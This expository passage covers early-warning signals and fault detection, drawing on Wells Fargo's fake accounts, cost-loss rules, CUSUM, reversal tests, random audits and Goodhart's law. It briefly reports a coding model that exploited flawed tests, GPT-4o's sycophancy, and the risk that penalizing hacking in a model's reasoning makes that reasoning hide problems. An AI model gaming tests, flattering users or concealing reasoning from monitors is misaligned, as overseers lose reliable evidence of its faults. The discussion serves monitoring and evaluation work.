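Users' clicks, visits and survey answers reveal little about a fault that users cannot see. To find it, someone has to examine the individual cases behind the metric. After the scandal, Wells Fargo began emailing customers shortly after an account was opened in their name to confirm that they had authorized it. It also hired outsiders to pose as customers in its branches. OpenAI's engineers exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified in a similar way.

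Such checks work best when the people who run them gain nothing from a good result. Wells Fargo checked on branch employees using deposits and phone numbers that the employees could alter. An email to the customer is harder to manipulate, though some employees had already replaced customers' email addresses with their own.

Complaints and staff reports need a standard of comparison, because every large bank gets complaints and a dismissal rate of 1% can look low. The 2004 report provided one by describing what happened when two other banks changed their incentives. A bank could also compare its own branches, or months with high and low sales targets. Wells Fargo's history can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because it doesn't show how often a similar rise in allegations passes without a scandal.

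These sources can reveal a fault years ahead without showing when the public will learn of it. In early 2016, allegations at Wells Fargo were a third below their peak and customers were putting money into more than 95% of new accounts. Investigators could still find the accounts that employees had opened years before, so the recent improvement did not mean that the danger was passing. A hidden fault with a 2% chance of coming out each month has a 48% chance of staying hidden for three years, and its chance of coming out the next month is still 2%.

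The organisation may still learn from outsiders when the fault will become public, for instance if a journalist asks for comment or a regulator opens talks. Wells Fargo's directors heard about the settlement negotiations throughout the spring and summer of 2016, while customers were giving the bank its highest loyalty score of the year.

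## How to choose and test a warning signal

A rise in complaints at a bank, or a drop in entropy during a training run, rarely proves that a collapse is coming. Whether to act on such a signal depends on how likely a collapse is after the signal appears, how much money or effort the response would take, and how much damage it would prevent.

### What an alarm is worth

The warning rule in the earlier example catches 80% of collapses but also flags 10% of healthy cases. Suppose a company applies it to each of its products every quarter. If 2% of these product-quarters end in collapse, the chance of a collapse after an alarm is only 14%, though that is seven times the base rate. To make half of the alarms true without missing more collapses, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1.6%. If a second alarm with the same error rates also went off, the probability would rise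 to 57%, but only if the two alarms' errors were unrelated, which would not be the case for variance and autocorrelation computed from the same data.

Weather forecasters have a rule for acting on such probabilities. Let $C$ be the cost of a response and $L$ the loss it would avoid if the collapse were really coming. Responding costs $C$ in every case, while doing nothing costs an extra $pL$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of collapse. It therefore pays to act when

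$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting, traces this cost-loss model to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

Suppose a timely response would avoid a $1 million loss. Pausing a rollout costs $50,000, so the company should pause if the chance of collapse is above 5%. An alarm that indicates a 14% chance is enough to justify a pause, but not to justify withdrawing a profitable redesign, which costs $300,000 and would require a chance above 30%. If the pause would prevent only half of the loss, its threshold doubles to 10%, and the alarm still justifies it.

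| Policy | Average cost per product-quarter |
|---|---|
| Never pause | $20,000 |
| Always pause | $50,000 |
| Pause after an alarm | $9,700 |
| Pause only before real collapses | $1,000 |

With this alarm, the company gets 54% of the savings that perfect foresight would bring. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) points out that this share is highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Here, the share peaks at 70%, for a response costing $20,000. The alarm is worthless for responses costing more than $140,000, which aren't justified even when it sounds, and for those costing less than about $4,500, which the company would do better to take every quarter. Du Plessis and colleagues make the same point about actions that cost nothing.

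Costs also determine where to set the alarm's threshold. A common method picks the threshold closest to perfect classification. Suppose a lower threshold would miss 10% of collapses instead of 20%, but give false alarms in 20% of healthy quarters instead of 10%. The two thresholds are then equally close to perfect. But with the $50,000 pause, the lower threshold raises the average cost from $9,700 to $12,700. With a $5,000 response that avoids the same loss, it lowers the average cost from $4,570 to $3,070. A company with both responses available should use the lower threshold for the $5,000 response and the higher one for the pause.

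*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) estimates the expected total cost at each candidate threshold for sensors on a bridge. The best threshold differs from sensor to sensor, and the warning should come earlier when a failure would be more expensive.

A late alarm is less useful because the response can no longer prevent much of the harm. Du Plessis and colleagues separate the time people need to decide from the time an action takes to work. If managers take 10 days to agree on a fix and engineers take another 25 to deliver it, an alarm 30 days before a collapse comes too late to prevent it. The alarm may still leave time to prepare, for example by postponing a large purchase of servers.

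### Noticing a change quickly

Where prediction fails, a company can still try to detect the change soon after it begins. This is harder than it sounds if the change is small compared with ordinary daily variation. The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain how it works:

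1. The analyst describes the metric on ordinary days by a probability distribution $f_0$, and on days after the change by another, $f_1$.
2. Each day's value $x$ gets the score $\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$, which is positive if the value fits the changed state better.
3. The analyst adds the score to a running total, and sets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
4. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold $b$.

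In symbols, the total after day $n$ is

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right).$$

Suppose the number of returning users follows a bell curve, and the company wants to detect a lasting fall of half a standard deviation. If $x$ is the number of standard deviations by which a day falls short of normal, the score is $0.5x - 0.125$. Five days might look like this:

| Day | Shortfall $x$ | Score | Running total |
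|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.625 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.075 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.725 |

Without the reset on day 2, months of good days would build up a large negative total, and a real decline would have to cancel it before the alarm could go off.

After the change, the average daily score equals the KL divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$, written $D$. A threshold of $\ln T$ keeps the average time between false alarms to at least $T$ days. The total therefore needs roughly

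$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln T}{D}$$

days to reach the threshold. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence: each observation supplies $D$ units on average, and rarer false alarms require more units before stopping. For a bell curve that shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$. With a shift of half a standard deviation and one false alarm per 1,000 days, the delay is $6.9/0.125$, or about 55 days.

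This figure is cautious. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) gives more precise formulas, which the statistician David Siegmund published in 1985. According to these, a threshold of $\ln 1{,}000$ would produce a false alarm only about once in 14,000 days. If the company lowers the threshold until false alarms come once per 1,000 days, the delay drops to about 31 days. An alarm that looked at each day separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 208 days on average.

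Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case detection delay when false alarms are rare (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024). Moustakides later proved that it achieves exactly the shortest delay.

A better signal therefore helps more than a better alarm rule. Halving the size of the shift makes the delay about four times as long, while making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 18 days. The hallucination study used the method to detect when a language model starts making things up partway through an answer. It estimated $D$ at about 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word), so with one false alarm per 1,000 tokens, the formula gives a delay of only two tokens.

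The calculation assumes that days are independent and that the analyst knows both distributions. But returning users follow weekly and seasonal patterns, and a run of bad days after a holiday would cause extra false alarms unless the analyst allowed for it. If the size of the change is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from the data as they arrive. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this detects the change nearly as fast as knowing its size would when false alarms are rare, but it requires keeping past observations. False alarms also add up across metrics, so a company that watches 100 unrelated metrics, each with one false alarm per 1,000 days, will get a false alarm about every ten days.

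### Timing a recovery

Someone who only monitors a system has to use its ordinary fluctuations to infer how fast it recovers, as *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) explains. An experimenter can instead disturb the system slightly and time the recovery.

Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu tested this on yeast in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* (2018). The yeast grows cooperatively and dies out if its density falls too low. They controlled the death rate by diluting the yeast. At dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300, they started populations below their stable density and measured how fast the yeast grew back. Recovery was slower at 1,300. They extended this trend to the point where recovery would stop, and so forecast collapse at a dilution factor of 1,582.

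Real populations survived at 1,400 and died out at 1,600, so the forecast fell in the right range. A model that the researchers fitted to their observations put the threshold at about 1,505. If that is correct, the forecast overstated the margin remaining at 1,300 by more than a third. The recoveries also indicated two things that rising variance and autocorrelation do not reveal: that the collapse would be sudden, and how large a shock a population could survive at 1,400.

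A disturbance has to be large enough to stand out from the noise, which makes the test risky near a threshold. *Evidence for ‘critical slowing down’ in seagrass* reports an experiment that cleared patches of a coastal meadow. In the most stressed zone, the larger clearing had still not recovered after three and a half years, and the researchers thought they might have nearly tipped the zone into another state. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* suggests a safer design. In its simulations, removing all the vegetation from 1% of a landscape was enough to show slower recovery near the threshold.

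A discussion site could try something similar by pausing notifications for a day in 400 randomly chosen communities and comparing them with 400 others. It should pick whole communities, because activity recovers when members reply to one another. Suppose the pause lowers activity by one standard deviation of its weekly variation. A week later, 37% of that drop would remain if the recovery rate were 1 per week, and 61% if it were 0.5. If communities fluctuate independently, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so one test could distinguish the two rates.

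The comparison group also helps establish whether recovery has slowed, which passive data can leave unclear. If news stories run for longer, autocorrelation rises even when recovery hasn't slowed. But both groups of communities react to the same stories, so the difference between them still shrinks at the true recovery rate. This is still a proposal for online services, because the evidence comes from living populations and simulations.

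### Reversing a change for some users

If a company suspects that a particular change caused a problem, it can run a reversal test by restoring the old version for a random group. Unlike a holdout, which has to exist from the start, a reversal test can begin when the suspicion arises. If passive data show that visits fell after a redesign, the test can show whether restoring the old design brings them back.

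The result also helps distinguish an ordinary decline from a tipping point. In the two-state model that Ashwin and colleagues used, restoring the old conditions does not restore the old level of activity. If activity stays low in communities that get the old version back, the company may have crossed a tipping point, or the most active members may have left.

The closest evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes. Google's advertising team made a similar comparison when it showed the same ads to two groups that it had treated differently for months. In the experiment with the coding model that exploited its tests, hacking nearly stopped after the researchers repaired the tests but returned quickly when they brought back the flawed ones, so the underlying vulnerability had remained even though the behaviour had recovered.

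A reversal test cannot reach people who left before it began, so it understates the total harm. The analysis should count everyone in each group at the start, including those who leave during the test, or the average will cover only the people who stayed. The test also requires that the old version still exist, so Digg could not have run one after its engineers wiped the old site within hours of the launch.

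### Scoring a random sample

None of these methods helps if the company measures only the proxy and the proxy keeps rising. A random audit measures the target directly in a small sample. For instance, experts could check 50 randomly chosen chatbot answers a day, or a bank could ask 50 random customers whether they authorized their new accounts.

Even small samples are quite informative. If 300 random cases contain no fault, the fault rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce no faults only 5% of the time. Audit results can also feed a CUSUM. If the fault rate doubles from 2% to 4%, each case supplies 0.0079 units of evidence, so 50 cases a day supply 0.40. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, the formula gives a delay of about 17 days at 50 cases a day and about 87 days at ten.

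Estimating how common faults are requires a random sample. OpenAI's engineers audited only the SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had trouble solving. This was a sensible way to look for faults, but the share of faulty problems in that group is a poor guide to the share among the other 362. A company can use both a random sample to track the fault rate and a targeted one to find new kinds of fault.

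The evidence for such audits is encouraging but comes from individual cases. In the coding experiment, the complete tests showed that true performance was falling when the training reward did not, and Wells Fargo's investigators found the fault in its sales metric by examining accounts. Audits also depend on the standard the auditors apply. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so asking a larger random sample of them for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would not have exposed the sycophancy.

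### Testing the signal before relying on it

A study of icy roads is a good model for validating a warning signal. In *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, Yi and Seo (2026) used sensor records of 2,427 occasions when ice began to form on South Korean expressways. They compared the hours before each with ordinary periods when no ice formed. The trends in variance and autocorrelation had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

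They then checked whether their procedure could have detected slowing. On artificial data in which autocorrelation rose by 0.045 over 12 hours, it had an AUC of 0.64. It could not detect a rise of 0.01, so the study rules out strong but not weak slowing. The result was almost the same for 3,091 icing events at 127 other stations.

Ice was still predictable from ordinary measurements. The table shows forecasts for the next three hours, with each alarm set to catch about 80% of icing events.

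| Information used | AUC | False alarms per station per day | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road temperature | 0.736 | 15.7 | 157 minutes |
| Road temperature and humidity | 0.839 | 6.7 | 147 minutes |
| The same, plus recent and accumulated conditions | 0.885 | 4.0 | 151 minutes |

Even the best of these alarms gave about four false alarms a day, because ice was rare. Adding weather data from the surrounding area cut false alarms to 1.5 a day but shortened the lead time to 128 minutes. The AUC alone would not have shown the number of false alarms or this trade-off.

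Yi and Seo tested their forecasts on stations they had not used for training. A company should likewise hold out whole products and later periods, since two quarters of the same product resemble each other. Performance will probably drop on new cases. When Yi and Seo applied the third model in the table to the other 127 stations without retraining it, false alarms rose to 6.6 a day.

A company should fix the alarm threshold, the smoothing and the forecast length before anyone looks at the test data. Proverbio and colleagues chose the threshold for their beehive alarm using the outcomes of the same ten hives they then tried it on, and they call the result exploratory. They also did not know exactly when each colony died, so they could not tell how early the alarms came. A company should decide in advance which date counts as the collapse. It should count an alarm as correct only if the alarm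 leaves enough time for the planned response and the collapse follows before a stated deadline.

The test needs healthy cases to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy. Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with replicates avoid the problem entirely. A company has something similar if it keeps records of every product-quarter, including uneventful ones, but it may need many of them. Estimating an 80% catch rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes 16 collapses. At a base rate of 2%, that means about 800 product-quarters, or ten years of data from 20 products.

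Finally, the signal should be tested against the plain trend, because a complicated signal isn't worth maintaining if it doesn't improve on the trend's forecast. In the hives, falling average temperature gave better warning than variance or autocorrelation. For a website, the trend might be the four-week change in returning users.

Acting on alarms makes them harder to evaluate. If the company prevents half of the collapses that its alarm correctly predicts, those alarms will look false, and the apparent share of true alarms will drop from 14% to 7%. The company can avoid this by recording alarms without acting on them at first. Later, it can withhold an inexpensive response after a random share of alarms and compare the outcomes.

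### When the warning signal becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to warning signals too. At Wells Fargo, the share of new accounts with money in them became a less reliable sign of trouble once the bank tied pay to it. Penalizing a language model for signs of hacking in its written reasoning may likewise make that reasoning a less reliable warning.

An alarm's own record may not reveal the problem. Suppose managers lose their bonuses when the alarm goes off, so they find ways to keep the signal below its threshold. This prevents half of all alarms, true and false alike:

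| Per 1,000 product-quarters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 114 | 57 |
| Collapses caught | 16 | 8 |
| Collapses missed | 4 | 12 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 14% | 14% |

The company sees fewer alarms, and those that remain are as reliable as before. It can learn that something is wrong only from the missed collapses, after the damage has happened.

Interventions can also distort a signal without anyone gaming it. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that a policy may make a system more stable by one measure while narrowing the range of shocks it can survive, so the usual indicators become misleading. For example, if a website sent more reminders after every dip in activity, visits would recover faster even though users were no more willing to stay.

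For these reasons, a company should keep some measures out of optimization, especially the ones closest to the target, such as random audits and experts' judgments. It can use them to decide when to pause and investigate, but not to set bonuses or train a model.

This has a drawback, because the best measure of quality would also be the most useful one for improving the product. A partial solution is to use half of the audited cases for training and the other half for checking. This can reveal whether a model has memorized particular cases, but not whether it has learned to exploit a bias shared by all the auditors. Detecting the second problem requires different auditors or a different method for the cases used for checking.

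Even a measure that nobody trains on can become a target through repeated selection. Suppose a team audits 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the best score. If each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the winner will look nearly 4 points better than average by luck alone. The team can correct for this by auditing the winner again on fresh cases. But if the team keeps rejecting winners until one passes, the new audit becomes part of the selection too.
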